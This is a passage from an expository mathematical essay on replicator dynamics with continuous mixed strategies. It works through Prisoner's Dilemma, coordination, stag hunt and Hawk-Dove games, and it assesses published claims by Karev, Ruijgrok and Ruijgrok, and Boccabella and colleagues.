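Since the slope of $m(s)$ is the variance, $m(s)$ climbs steadily from the lowest value in the support to the highest and takes each value in between exactly once. If the balance point $m^*$ lies strictly between the two, exactly one tilt $s^*$ gives $m(s^*) = m^*$. The equation for the tilt can then be written as

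$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (B - A)\bigl(m^* - m(s)\bigr).$$

The tilt moves towards $s^*$ and stops there when $B > A$, as in Hawk-Dove, but moves away from $s^*$ and never stops when $B < A$, as in the coordination game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gain is always positive, so the tilt grows forever. The tilt never reverses in any of these games, because it would have to pass through a point where its speed is zero.

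A population's mean can thus stay strictly inside the range of its types only if $s$ stays finite. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok already know that the Hawk-Dove mean settles between 0 and 1, so they conclude that $s$ must have a finite limit $s^*$. The final distribution is then $P_0(x)e^{s^*x}/M(s^*)$, which contains every type that was there at the start.

The two Hawk-Dove populations that shared a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 1/16 show how much the rest of the starting distribution matters. Here $V = 2$ and $C = 4$, so the balance point is 1/2.

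- A quarter of the animals in one population are pure Doves, two thirds fight a quarter of the time and a twelfth are pure Hawks. Its tilt stops at about 2.32, where the three shares are 11, 52 and 37 per cent.
- Half of the animals in the other never fight, and half fight half the time. The balance point is now the top of the support, and only an infinite tilt can bring the mean there. Solving the equation gives $t = s + 2e^{s/2} - 2$, so $s$ grows only logarithmically. The mean is 0.49 at $t = 100$, and the Doves dwindle towards zero.

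If everyone has the same $x$, the range has no interior. The tilt can then grow without limit and the population stays the same, because multiplying a single type by $e^{sx}$ and rescaling has no effect.

### The closest population to the start

Karev also proved that, of all the distributions with the current mean, selection always produces the one that differs least from the starting distribution. The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions $R$ and $P_0$ it is

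$$D(R\,\|\,P_0) = \int_0^1 R(x)\,\ln\frac{R(x)}{P_0(x)}\,dx,$$

the average, over individuals drawn from $R$, of the logarithm of how much more common their type is in $R$ than in $P_0$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, since swapping $R$ and $P_0$ usually changes its value.

The proof takes a few lines once the straight line is available. Let $P_t$ be the population at time $t$, with mean $m$, and let $R$ be any other distribution with the same mean. Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives

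$$D(R\,\|\,P_0) = D(R\,\|\,P_t) + \int_0^1 R(x)\bigl(sx - \ln M(s)\bigr)\,dx.$$

The last integral is the average of a straight line, so it depends only on the mean of $R$ and equals $sm - \ln M(s)$. Replacing $R$ by $P_t$ shows that this number is $D(P_t\,\|\,P_0)$. Hence

$$D(R\,\|\,P_0) = D(R\,\|\,P_t) + D(P_t\,\|\,P_0),$$

and since the first term on the right is positive, $R$ is further from the start than $P_t$ is.

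With the even start and a tilt of 2, the mean is 0.657 and the divergence is 0.152. A density that rises in a straight line from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and has the same mean has a divergence of 0.166. Removing everyone below $x = 0.313$ and leaving the others evenly spread also gives this mean, with a divergence of 0.375.

The population can still move far from its start under this theorem. The divergence $sm(s) - \ln M(s)$ changes at a rate of $s\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$ per unit of tilt, and the tilt never reverses direction, so the divergence rises for as long as selection continues. In Hawk-Dove it levels off, because the tilt has a finite limit. Karev showed that in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in coordination games the divergence grows without limit if the starting density is positive everywhere. For the even start, the divergence is 0.65 at $s = 5$ and 1.30 at $s = 10$, and then grows roughly as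 $\ln s - 1$.

The divergence grows without limit only if the winning type had zero share at the start, as happens with any smooth density. If 1 per cent of the population are pure defectors from the beginning, their share can grow only 100-fold, so the divergence levels off at $\ln 100$, about 4.6, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why this is not a separate law of selection

One statistical rule for reasoning from incomplete information is to choose the distribution closest to a prior one among those that match a few known averages. Physicists have used a version of this rule to derive statistical mechanics. A standing objection, which Karev traces to Einstein, is that the statistics of a system should follow from its dynamics rather than be postulated. Karev (2009), in *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information*, showed that replicator equations meet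 this demand, since the minimum distance from the prior distribution follows from the equation. The later paper on games calls the principle the "invisible hand" that governs the selection of strategies.

That description overstates what the theorem adds. The proof above uses only the fact that the logarithm of current share over starting share is a straight line in $x$, so any process that produces exponential tilting has the same property, even without payoffs or competition. In one of the 2009 paper's examples, each tree in a forest has its own fixed death rate, and the trees play no game against each other. Among distributions with the same mean, the distribution of death rates in the surviving trees is still the closest to the original. The 2009 paper also proves a converse, that every family of distributions obtained by multiplying a starting distribution by a smoothly changing exponential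 factor solves some replicator equation.

The principle also cannot predict anything without the equation for the tilt. It gives the shape of the distribution only for a known mean, and the mean at each moment depends on $A$ and $B$.

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, similarly treats other optimising principles in evolutionary theory as statistical facts that happen to describe evolution. He also points out that the discrete-time replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. In the tilt solution, $P_0(x)$ corresponds to the prior probabilities, $e^{sx}$ to the likelihood of the evidence and $M(s)$ to the constant that makes the total 1.

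The principle also does not determine which averages to hold fixed. The mean of $x$ is the right one here because payoffs are linear in $x$. According to the general theorem in Karev's 2009 paper, if payoffs also contained a term in $x^2$ whose weight varied independently over time, the straight line would become a parabola, and the population would be the closest to its start among those with the current averages of $x$ and $x^2$.

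## Prisoner's Dilemma and coordination games: one strategy takes over

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from defecting (action I) is always positive, so the tilt $s$ grows without limit and the population concentrates on the largest $x$ present at the start. If the starting population includes pure defectors, or types arbitrarily close to them, everyone ends up defecting, as in the two-type model.

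If the starting population has no types at or near pure defection, some cooperation survives. When everyone's $x$ lies between $x_1$ and $x_2$, we can treat these two extremes as the actions of a new game, and any type in between as a mixture of the two. The new game's $A$ and $B$ are the old gains at $m = x_2$ and $m = x_1$, each multiplied by $x_2 - x_1$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are still positive, so the new game is of the same kind and the population concentrates at $x_2$. Boccabella and colleagues used this rescaling and then ran a simulation. Half of their starting population defected with probabilities between 0 and 1/4, and the other half with probabilities between 1/2 and 3/4. The population concentrated at 3/4, so everyone still cooperated a quarter of the time.

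### The last cooperation disappears slowly

Mixed strategies do not change where the Prisoner's Dilemma ends, but they have a large effect on how long it takes to get there. Take $A = 1$ and $B = 2$, and start with a mean of 0.5. If the population consists of two pure types, the equation $dm/dt = m(1-m)(2-m)$ integrates to

$$t = \Bigl[\tfrac12\ln m + \tfrac12\ln(2-m) - \ln(1-m)\Bigr]_{0.5}^{m}.$$

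Defection reaches 99 per cent after 4.1 units of time.

Now start with the types spread evenly from 0 to 1. For large $s$ the mean is $1 - 1/s$, so the tilt has to reach 100. Since $ds/dt = 2 - m(s)$, that takes

$$t = \int_0^{100}\frac{ds}{2 - m(s)} \approx 96.$$

The table also gives an intermediate case, a population with eleven equally common types.

| Starting population, mean 0.5 | Time to 90% defection | To 99% | To 99.9% |
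|---|---|---|---|
| Half pure cooperators, half pure defectors | 1.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Types 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 in equal shares | 5.6 | 22 | 44 |
| All types from 0 to 1, evenly spread | 8.2 | 96 | 994 |

Each tenfold reduction in cooperation takes another 2.3 units of time with two pure types, but about ten times the time already elapsed with the even spread of mixed strategies.

The variance explains the difference. The mean changes at a rate equal to the gain times the variance of $x$, and the gain approaches $A$ as defection takes over. In a population of pure types the variance is $m(1-m)$, which is close to $1-m$ near the end. Cooperation then declines at a rate proportional to itself, and $1-m$ shrinks like $e^{-At}$. An evenly spread population turns into an exponential curve piled up against $x = 1$, and the variance of such a curve is the square of its average distance from 1. So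 near the end

$$\frac{d(1-m)}{dt} \approx -A(1-m)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1 - m \approx \frac{1}{At}.$$

The payoff of a type that defects 99 per cent of the time is lower than a pure defector's by only a hundredth of the gain from defecting. With $A = 1$, its number relative to pure defectors therefore takes about 69 units of time to halve. By then selection has removed nearly all the types that did much worse, and the remaining types differ only slightly in payoff.

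The remaining cooperation is also distributed differently. When a population of two pure types reaches 99 per cent defection, one individual in a hundred always cooperates and the others never do. At the same level of defection, nearly everybody in the population that began evenly spread cooperates occasionally. Half the individuals defect with probability 0.993 or more, and fewer than one in 20,000 cooperates more than a tenth of the time.

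### What sets the speed

The $1/(At)$ law depends on how many near-defectors there are at the start. Smerlak and Youssef (2015), in *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics*, studied populations whose members reproduce at different fixed rates, with some maximum rate. They proved that the distribution of rates eventually takes a shape that depends only on how the starting density behaves near the maximum, and that its variance falls like $1/t^2$. In the present model the tilt takes the place of time. If the starting density near $x = 1$ is proportional to $(1-x)^\beta$, then

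$$1 - m \approx \frac{1+\beta}{s} \approx \frac{1+\beta}{At}.$$

The even spread has $\beta = 0$. A density of $2(1-x)$, which falls to zero at pure defection, has $\beta = 1$ and takes about 190 units of time to reach 99 per cent in the example. The height of the density at $x = 1$ does not appear in the formula, provided it is positive, because doubling it doubles both the number of near-defectors and the number of almost-as-good types they have to displace.

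Convergence is exponential only if a gap separates the top type from all the others. If the next type is a distance $\delta$ below pure defection, its share relative to the pure defectors shrinks like $e^{-\delta s}$, and so eventually like $e^{-A\delta t}$. The eleven types in the table have $\delta = 0.1$, so they eventually converge exponentially, but at a tenth of the rate for two pure types. Without a gap, convergence is slower than exponential even if some of the population starts as pure defectors. If 1 per cent are pure defectors and the rest are evenly spread, $1-m$ eventually falls like $99/s^2$, which is faster than $1/s$ but much slower than any exponential.

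This matters when interpreting computer simulations, because a population can appear to have converged long before it has. In their main runs, Boccabella and colleagues used payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperators, 1.1 for a defector facing a cooperator, 0.001 for mutual defectors and 0 for a cooperator facing a defector. In the notation used here, $A = 0.001$ and $B = 0.1$, so the incentive to defect becomes very small as defectors take over. Starting from an even spread, they plotted the density up to time 1,000 and the mean up to time 1,500, and found that the density concentrated at pure defection, as the theory predicts. The same happened when they started from a parabola-shaped density. But for the even start, the tilt equation gives a mean of only 0.93 at time 1,000 and 0.94 at time 1,500, whereas a population of just the two pure types would be at 0.994 by time 1,000. The population of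 pure types takes about 720 units of time to reach 99 per cent defection, and the evenly spread population takes about 31,000.

Karev's runs use a simpler game, in which cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by a fixed amount and benefits only the other player. Defecting then raises a player's payoff by the same amount against every opponent, so $A = B$ and the tilt is that amount multiplied by time. Karev points out that the types in this case behave like independent clones, each growing exponentially at its own rate.

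With a saving of 1, Karev started one population, mostly near-cooperators, from an exponential curve with a mean of 0.1. That curve is the even spread with a tilt of $-10$, so it takes 10 units of time to flatten out and another 100 to reach 99 per cent defection. A population of two pure types with the same starting mean reaches 99 per cent in 6.8 units. Karev started another population from a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Its peak moves up by 0.005 per unit of time and reaches pure defection at time 100, and the mean passes 0.99 a little before time 200. Smerlak and Youssef describe the same sequence in general terms. A population far from the maximum moves as a bell curve, then changes to the lopsided shape once it has no variation left above the peak.

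### In a coordination game the starting mean decides

In the coordination example, where $A = 2$ and $B = -1$, the mean obeys

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = (3m - 1)\,\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

A mean above 1/3 therefore keeps rising and a mean below 1/3 keeps falling, and the population concentrates at the top or bottom of its support, respectively.

Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok state that in any coordination game, the population ends at $x = 1$ if the starting mean exceeds $m^*$ and at $x = 0$ if it is below $m^*$. The two-type model has the same threshold, and the shape of the distribution does not affect it. Three starting densities illustrate this.

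| Starting density | Starting mean | Outcome | Time until the mean is within 0.01 of its limit | Same starting mean, two pure types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1/2 | everyone at $x = 1$, earning 2 | 55 | 3.3 |
| $2(1-x)$ | 1/3 | no change | – | – |
| $3(1-x)^2$ | 1/4 | everyone at $x = 0$, earning 1 | 114 | 5.1 |

The approach is as slow as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for the same reason. For the even start, $x$ falls short of 1 by about $1/(At)$ once it is near 1. Near $x = 0$ the gain tends to $B$, so the mean of the third population falls like $1/(|B|t)$.

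Because only the mean counts, the outcome can go against the majority. Suppose that 80 per cent of the population play I with probability 0.2 and the others always play it. Most individuals are below the threshold, but the mean, 0.36, is above it, and the whole population ends up playing I. If instead 80 per cent play I with probability 0.4 and the others never play it, most individuals are above the threshold, but the mean, 0.32, is below it, and I disappears.

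A population with density $2(1-x)$ has a mean of exactly 1/3, so both actions earn the same and nothing changes. The same is true of every other population with that mean. A disturbance that reshuffles the types without moving the mean therefore leaves the population at rest, but even a slight shift in the mean grows. Boccabella and colleagues analysed such disturbances by keeping only the terms proportional to their size, and found that the deviation of the mean grows exponentially, faster when the variance is larger. With the payoffs included, the growth rate is $(A-B)\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$. For the density $2(1-x)$, the variance is 1/18 and the rate is 1/6. For two pure types at the same mean, the rate is 2/3, so the mixed population moves away from the threshold at a quarter of the speed.

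In Karev's example of a coordination game with $A = 1$ and $B = -1$, the threshold is 1/2. Karev started with two populations that had nearly flat exponential distributions, one with a mean of 0.4992 and the other with a mean of 0.5008. The first ended at $x = 0$ and the second at $x = 1$, though their means took about 29 units of time to reach 0.4 and 0.6. Two populations with bell-curve distributions and means of 0.499 and 0.501 also ended at opposite extremes. Karev concludes that any random perturbation could change the predicted outcome dramatically, which is true close to the threshold. But populations of only the two pure types, started from the same means, would also end at opposite extremes, so mixed strategies do not cause this sensitivity.

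The outcome depends on the support here too. If types range from 0.2 to 0.6 with a mean of 0.4, everyone ends up playing I with probability 0.6. The mean started above the threshold of 1/3 and moved towards the better convention, but each player earns 0.88, less than the 1 they would get if everyone always played II. If all types lie below 1/3, the mean can't reach the threshold, and the population moves to its lowest type from any starting distribution.

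### The stag hunt

In the example above, an evenly spread population settles on the better convention because the threshold is below one half. In the stag hunt, another coordination game, the threshold is above one half. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) takes the story from Rousseau's *A Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but a passing hare may tempt any of them away. In Skyrms's two-player version, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

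Let action I be hunting stag. Then $a = 4$, $b = 0$ and $c = d = 3$, so $A = 1$, $B = -3$ and $m^* = 3/4$. Everyone is better off if all hunt stag, but hunting hare is risk-dominant.

An evenly spread population has a mean of 1/2, well below the threshold. Stag hunting dies out, falling to 1 per cent of choices after about 36 units of time, and everybody ends with a payoff of 3 instead of 4. An exponential starting curve leads to stag hunting only if it is more than about 36 times as high at $x = 1$ as at $x = 0$. Skyrms argues that a population can't get from hunting hare to hunting stag under the replicator dynamics, because hunting hare has the greater payoff near the all-hare state.

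### Why randomising offers no way out

In this model, a population stuck at the worse outcome can't escape it through small changes, with each individual becoming slightly more cooperative or slightly more willing to hunt stag. A type's payoff is linear in $x$, so a randomiser's payoff always lies between the payoffs of the two pure actions. If the better outcome requires an action that currently has a lower payoff, using that action some of the time also gives a lower payoff.

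In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an individual who defects with probability $x$ earns less than a pure defector in the same population, by $(1-x)$ times the gain from defecting. Occasional cooperation benefits the current opponent, but the next opponent is a random member of the population who does not know about it and plays no differently. In the example with $A = 1$ and $B = 2$, everybody would be better off if the mean defection probability $m$ were lower, but no individual in an infinite population can change $m$.

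The obstacle in the stag hunt is a little different, since hunting stag is the better choice once enough others do it. In an all-hare population, a newcomer who hunts stag with probability $x$ earns $3(1-x)$, which is a loss of 0.3 when $x = 0.1$ and 0.03 when $x = 0.01$. Hunting stag becomes advantageous only when the population's mean probability of hunting stag exceeds 3/4. Randomisers also fail to coordinate with each other, because they choose independently. Two hunters who each hunt stag three quarters of the time do so together in only 9 cases out of 16, and they average 3 each, the same as they would get from hunting hare.

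The replicator equation here assumes random meetings, and dropping that assumption does help. Skyrms describes work with Robin Pemantle in which hunters learn whom to hunt with, returning more often to partners who have brought them higher payoffs. Stag hunters come to associate with one another. If they do so quickly compared with how often people change strategy, stag hunters prosper, and imitation slowly converts the hare hunters.

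Players can also let their moves depend on what happened before, as Tit for Tat does. In Skyrms's example, players who always defect meet Trigger players, who cooperate until the other defects and then retaliate. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a probability of 0.6 that the match continues after each round, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which Trigger spreads only if its share starts above 2/3. Cooperation can now last, but choosing randomly between the two strategies for each match still does not make it easier to reach. If players' probabilities of choosing Trigger are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Trigger's share starts at 1/2 and everyone ends up defecting.

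A larger set of conditional strategies can shrink the range of starting populations that end in defection. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) treats strategies as sequences of moves and identifies a set of starting populations from which the replicator dynamics can never reach all-out defection. If the sequences are too short, players gain more by defecting than they lose by repeating a low-payoff opening phase. As the sequences lengthen and players give more weight to the future, the share of starting populations that lead to all-out defection shrinks to zero.

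## Hawk-Dove: many different populations with the same average

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a coordination game that starts away from its threshold, the tilt $s$ never stops changing and one strategy takes over. In Hawk-Dove, with prize $V$ and harm from injury $C$, the gain from playing Hawk rather than Dove is $(V - Cm)/2$. This is positive when the mean $m$ is below $V/C$ and negative when it is above, so selection pushes the mean towards $V/C$.

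### Any distribution with the right mean is at rest

The share of type $x$ grows at the relative rate $\frac{C}{2}(V/C - m)(x - m)$. If the mean $m$ equals $V/C$, this rate is zero for every $x$, so every distribution with mean $V/C$ is at rest. The only other populations at rest are those in which everyone has the same $x$, so there is no variation for selection to act on.

Take $V = 2$ and $C = 6$, so that $A = -2$, $B = 1$ and the balance point is 1/3. A population of one third pure Hawks and two thirds pure Doves is at rest, and so is a population in which every animal plays Hawk with probability 1/3. In both populations, every animal earns 2/3 per contest on average. Both opponents fight in one contest out of nine, because they meet at random and choose independently.

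An observer who saw only contests between strangers could not tell these populations apart, but one who followed the same animal from one contest to the next could. In a population of pure types, an animal that played Hawk last time is certain to play Hawk again, whereas if every animal plays Hawk with probability 1/3, its last move doesn't help predict its next.

### Where the tilt stops

If the starting types lie on both sides of $V/C$, the tilt in the exact solution approaches the finite value $s^*$ at which the mean is $V/C$, and every starting type survives. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok remark that one might have expected everybody to end up playing the balance strategy instead.

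For a population that starts evenly spread from 0 to 1, the final tilt solves

$$\frac{1}{1 - e^{-s}} - \frac{1}{s} = \frac{1}{3},$$

which gives $s^* \approx -2.15$. The final density is about $2.43\,e^{-2.15x}$. It falls from 2.43 at pure Dove to 0.28 at pure Hawk, so it is 8.6 times as high at $x = 0$ as at $x = 1$. About 58 per cent of the animals now fight less than a third of the time, but a quarter still fight more than half the time.

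The table compares this population with three others in the same game. The first three start with a mean of 1/2.

| Starting population | Final tilt | Final population | Final variance of $x$ | Final rate of approach | Time until the mean is within 0.01 of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half pure Hawks, half pure Doves | −0.69 | 1/3 Hawks, 2/3 Doves | 0.222 | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| All types evenly spread | −2.15 | falling exponential curve | 0.067 | 0.20 | 12.5 |
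| Bell curve centred on 1/2, standard deviation 0.07 | −33 | same curve centred on 1/3 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 190 |
| Everyone at $x = 1/3$ | – | no change | 0 | – | 0 |

The rates come from the equation for the mean, which in Hawk-Dove reads

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -(B-A)\,\mathrm{Var}(x)\,(m - m^*).$$

Once the variance has settled, the distance between the mean and the balance point shrinks exponentially at the rate $(B-A)\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Here $B - A = 3$, so the rate is $3 \times 0.222 = 0.67$ for the pure types and $3 \times 0.067 = 0.20$ for the even start. The mean approaches the balance point more slowly with mixed strategies, but still exponentially, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the final population keeps some variance.

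### Which features of the start survive

Karev ran the same game, with $V = 2$ and $C = 6$, from two exponential starting distributions. On average, the animals fought a tenth of the time in one and nine tenths in the other. Both means went to 1/3. The exact solution shows that both populations also end in the same distribution as the one that started even. Selection multiplies each starting distribution by an exponential factor, so all three end up exponential, and only one exponential distribution between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/3.

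Two starting populations end in the same state exactly when one is a tilted version of the other, provided that their types lie on both sides of $V/C$. The final population therefore depends only on which family of tilted distributions the starting population belongs to. Karev's bell curve belongs to a different family, so it ends as a bell curve.

A temporary change in payoffs also has no lasting effect, because selection does not remove any type. Suppose a population that started evenly spread has settled at a tilt of −2.15, and injuries then become less harmful, so that $C$ falls from 6 to 4. The balance point rises to 1/2. Only a tilt of zero gives a mean of 1/2, so the population returns to the even spread. If $C$ goes back up to 6, the population returns to the falling exponential curve.

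### When all types lie on one side

If every animal fights more often than $V/C$, the gain from fighting stays negative, the tilt goes to minus infinity, and the population concentrates on its least aggressive type. If every animal fights less often than $V/C$, the population concentrates on its most aggressive type. In both cases, this is the type nearest to $V/C$.

For example, let $V = 2$ and $C = 6$ again, with types initially spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Everyone ends up fighting half the time and earning 1/4 per contest, compared with 2/3 at the balance point. The mean approaches 0.5 slowly, and at time $t$ it is still about $2/t$ away.

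The approach is even slower if the range of types starts at the balance point, because the gain then shrinks along with the variance. With types spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean exceeds 1/3 by about $1/\sqrt{6t}$, which is still 0.04 after 100 units of time.

New types can move a population past such a limit. In *Well-mixed populations*, Hauert (2004) simulated 10,000 individuals whose offspring differ slightly from their parents. The average probability of giving way started at only 1 per cent and still moved to the balance point.

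### The balance strategy gains ground but need not take over

Playing Hawk with probability $V/C$ is the only evolutionarily stable strategy of the game. To see how animals that use it fare in a mixed population, put $x = m^*$ into the growth rate:

$$\frac{d\ln P(m^*, t)}{dt} = (B-A)(m - m^*)^2.$$

A square is never negative and $B - A$ is positive, so the share of the balance type never falls. This is true of no other type, because any other type loses share whenever the mean lies between that type and the balance point.

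The growth rate is the expression from the test for evolutionary stability, $E(m^*, y) - E(y, y)$, with the population mean $m$ in place of the opponent's strategy $y$. The two match because the average payoff in a population with mean $m$ is $E(m, m)$.

But the advantage disappears as the mean arrives at the balance point. The mean approaches exponentially, so the total gain is finite. Adding up the growth rate over all time gives

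$$\ln\frac{P(m^*, \infty)}{P_0(m^*)} = s^*m^* - \ln M(s^*).$$

The right-hand side is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the final population and the starting one, so the balance type gains more when selection moves the population further. For the even start the divergence is 0.173, so the density at $x = 1/3$ rises by a factor of $e^{0.173}$, or 19 per cent. The density of pure Doves rises by 143 per cent over the same period, so the balance type does not grow fastest, even though it never loses share.

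Suppose a population starts far from balance, with 98 per cent pure Hawks, 1 per cent pure Doves and 1 per cent balance players, who use the evolutionarily stable strategy of fighting a third of the time. The balance players increase tenfold, but only to 10 per cent of the population, while Doves end at 60 per cent and Hawks at 30 per cent. The few initial Doves are enough to keep the balance players in the minority. Without them, every type would have fought at least a third of the time, and the balance players would have taken over completely.

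Oechssler and Riedel compare two groups. In one, everyone plays each of two actions with equal probability. In the other, half the members always play one action and half always play the other. They argue that we can't expect evolution to select between the groups because both have the same mean strategy. That is right at any single moment, since the groups have the same average payoff.

When the population is away from balance, a group of Hawks and Doves doesn't keep growing at the same rate as mixed strategists with the same average. In the population that began with 98 per cent Hawks, consider the Doves together with half as many Hawks. This group fights a third of the time on average, as the balance players do, so both start out growing at the same rate. But the balance players increase tenfold and the group fortyfold, because Doves become a larger share of the group and raise its average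 payoff, while the balance players all play the same strategy. Once the population's mean reaches $V/C$, payoffs are equal and the two groups stop diverging.

### Newcomers in a settled population

When the mean is $V/C$, a rare newcomer of any type earns the same as everyone else. If balance players join a settled population of Hawks and Doves and make up a tenth of it, the mean stays at $V/C$ and they remain a tenth of the population.

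Hauert states that when one resident type is below the balance point and another is above it, a new type meets the conditions for invading both residents or neither. That does not hold in general. Suppose that half the animals fight a sixth of the time and the other half fight half the time, which again gives a mean of 1/3. Pure Doves could invade a population of only the second type, but not one of only the first. In the mixture, Doves earn the same as both residents.

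Newcomers of any other type shift the mean slightly. Selection then returns the mean to $V/C$, but the newcomers remain and the proportions of the other types have changed. Repeated arrivals can therefore move the population a long way through the set of rest states while its mean stays almost the same.

In a coordination game, $B - A$ is negative, so the balance type's growth law has the opposite sign. Its share never rises, and it falls whenever the mean is away from the threshold. With $A = 2$ and $B = -1$, its relative rate of change is $-3(m - 1/3)^2$. The mean moves further from 1/3 over time, so the rate doesn't shrink toward zero. It tends to $-4/3$ if the population converges to all I and to $-1/3$ if it converges to all II, so the balance type dies out exponentially in both cases.

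### "Selection of everybody"

Karev describes natural selection in Hawk-Dove as non-Darwinian "selection of everybody", in contrast to the Darwinian "selection of the fittest" in the other games.

The second phrase is better, but it also needs qualifying, because selection in Hawk-Dove does not affect all types equally. In the evenly spread population above, the density of pure Hawks falls by 72 per cent while that of pure Doves more than doubles. Types with above-average payoffs spread and the others decline, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The only difference is that in Hawk-Dove this process makes the payoffs equal before any type disappears, which I don't consider non-Darwinian.

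Survival also depends on the model's infinite population, as it does for the last pure cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If injuries are very harmful, with $V = 2$ and $C = 200$, the balance point is 0.01, and an evenly spread population reaches it with a tilt of −100. The share of animals that fight more than a fifth of the time then falls from 80 per cent to about two in a billion. Nunn and colleagues model how chance also removes types after payoffs have become equal.

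Finally, everybody survives only if the starting types lie on both sides of $V/C$, which Karev's assumption that both pure types are present guarantees.

Karev adds that the game may help explain how species with potentially lethal weapons persist. The argument is that selection on individuals restrains fighting because of the risk of injury, so we need not suppose that animals hold back for the good of the species. This argument depends only on the mean settling at $V/C$, so the model with two pure types supports it equally well.

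### A disputed claim about stability

Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok describe the set of all distributions with mean $V/C$ as asymptotically stable, meaning that populations near the set return to it. Boccabella and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They say that in both Hawk-Dove and coordination games, no continuous distribution that is at rest and has the balance mean is linearly stable, meaning stable against very small disturbances.

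The claim rests on the same first-order calculation that they used for the coordination threshold. Let $\bar P(x)$ be a distribution at rest with mean $m^*$. Add a small disturbance $g(x)$ whose total is zero, and let $\mu$ be the resulting shift in the mean. The gain from action I was zero and is now $(A-B)\mu$. To first order, the disturbance therefore changes according to

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t} = (A-B)\,\mu\,(x - m^*)\,\bar P(x).$$

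Multiplying by $x$ and integrating gives

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = (A-B)\,\mathrm{Var}(x)\,\mu.$$

Boccabella and colleagues omit the factor $A - B$, which they write as $a + d - b - c$, from the corresponding equations. Without it, the shift in the mean grows in every game, at a rate equal to the variance. In a coordination game $A - B$ is positive, so the omission changes the speed of growth but the claim still holds. In Hawk-Dove $A - B = -C/2$, which is negative, so the shift dies out and the claim is wrong.

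It also conflicts with another result in the same paper. The equation for the mean does contain the factor, and Boccabella and colleagues use it to show that the Hawk-Dove mean converges to the balance point from either side, so a small shift in the mean disappears instead of growing exponentially.

The disturbance itself does not vanish completely. If the initial shift in the mean is $\mu_0$, the first-order equation gives a final disturbance of

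$$g_\infty(x) = g_0(x) - \frac{\mu_0}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}\,(x - m^*)\,\bar P(x).$$

This does not affect the mean, but it is usually not zero. The population settles in a rest state close to the original one instead of returning to it. Whether that counts as stable depends on the definition of stability.

*Kinetic and Related Models* published the paper by Boccabella and colleagues in March 2011. The slides of a January 2012 talk, Boccabella (2012), *Continuous Models in Evolutionary Game Theory*, still listed these rest states as not linearly stable, as the 2010 manuscript had.

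Boccabella and colleagues support their claim with a simulation of Hawk-Dove with $V = 1$ and $C = 36/17$, where the balance point is $17/36$, or 0.472. The density $1 + \frac23x - x^2$ has exactly this mean, and their numerical method left the density unchanged. They then added a small wave, $0.02\sin(2\pi x)$, and ran the simulation up to time 1,000. The mean converged to 0.472, but the density appeared to drift slowly towards a single strategy.

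The exact solution for this starting distribution is very different. The wave lowers the mean by 0.0032, to 0.469. The variance of $x$ is 0.077, so a tilt of about $0.0032/0.077 = 0.04$ brings the mean back. This tilt lowers the density at $x = 0$ and raises it at $x = 1$, each by about 2 per cent, with smaller changes in between. The shift in the mean halves roughly every 8.5 units of time, so the population should have stopped changing long before time 1,000.

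A longer run could not produce the concentration either. A population concentrated on one strategy with a mean of 0.472 would need a spike at $x = 0.472$, but the logarithm of the ratio of each type's current share to its starting share is linear in $x$, so it cannot peak in the middle. The drift in the simulation is therefore not a property of the replicator equation.

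## When a distribution of strategies counts as stable

A rest state is stable if populations that start close to it stay close. In the two-type model, a single share describes the population, so two populations are close when their shares are close. With a continuum of types, "close" can be defined in several ways, and whether a rest state is stable can depend on the definition.

### Two meanings of "close"

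The strong distance between two populations $P$ and $Q$ compares the shares that they give to the same group of types:

$$\|P - Q\| = 2\max_G |P(G) - Q(G)|,$$

where $G$ runs over all sets of mixing probabilities. It lies between 0 and 2. If everyone in one population has $x = 0.33$ and everyone in the other has $x = 0.34$, the group $\{0.33\}$ contains all of the first population and none of the second, so the distance is 2. All Hawks and all Doves are no further apart than that. Oechssler and Riedel admit that this looks implausible at first sight. They defend it on the ground that every single individual would have to mutate to turn one population into the other, which would be very rare.

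Two populations are close in the weak sense if one would turn into the other when a few individuals change their strategies a lot and many change theirs a little. On the interval from 0 to 1, we can measure this closeness by the smallest average change in $x$ needed to turn one population into the other.

| Change to a population in which everyone has $x = 0.33$ | Strong distance | Average change in $x$ |
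|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent switch to $x = 1$ | 0.02 | 0.0067 |
| Everyone moves to $x = 0.34$ | 2 | 0.01 |
| Everyone moves to $x = 1$ | 2 | 0.67 |

Oechssler and Riedel chose the strong distance partly because it lets them treat games whose payoffs jump, whereas the weak distance requires continuous payoffs. The payoff $E(x, y)$ is continuous, so both can be used here. Cressman and Hofbauer (2004), in *Measure Dynamics on a One-Dimensional Continuous Trait Space*, prefer the weak distance because they think it better describes evolutionary convergence. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005), in *Stability of the Replicator Equation*, often also require that no type in the population lies far from the rest state. Under that requirement, the first population in the table is no longer close to a population with everyone at 0.33.

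### Staying close and coming back

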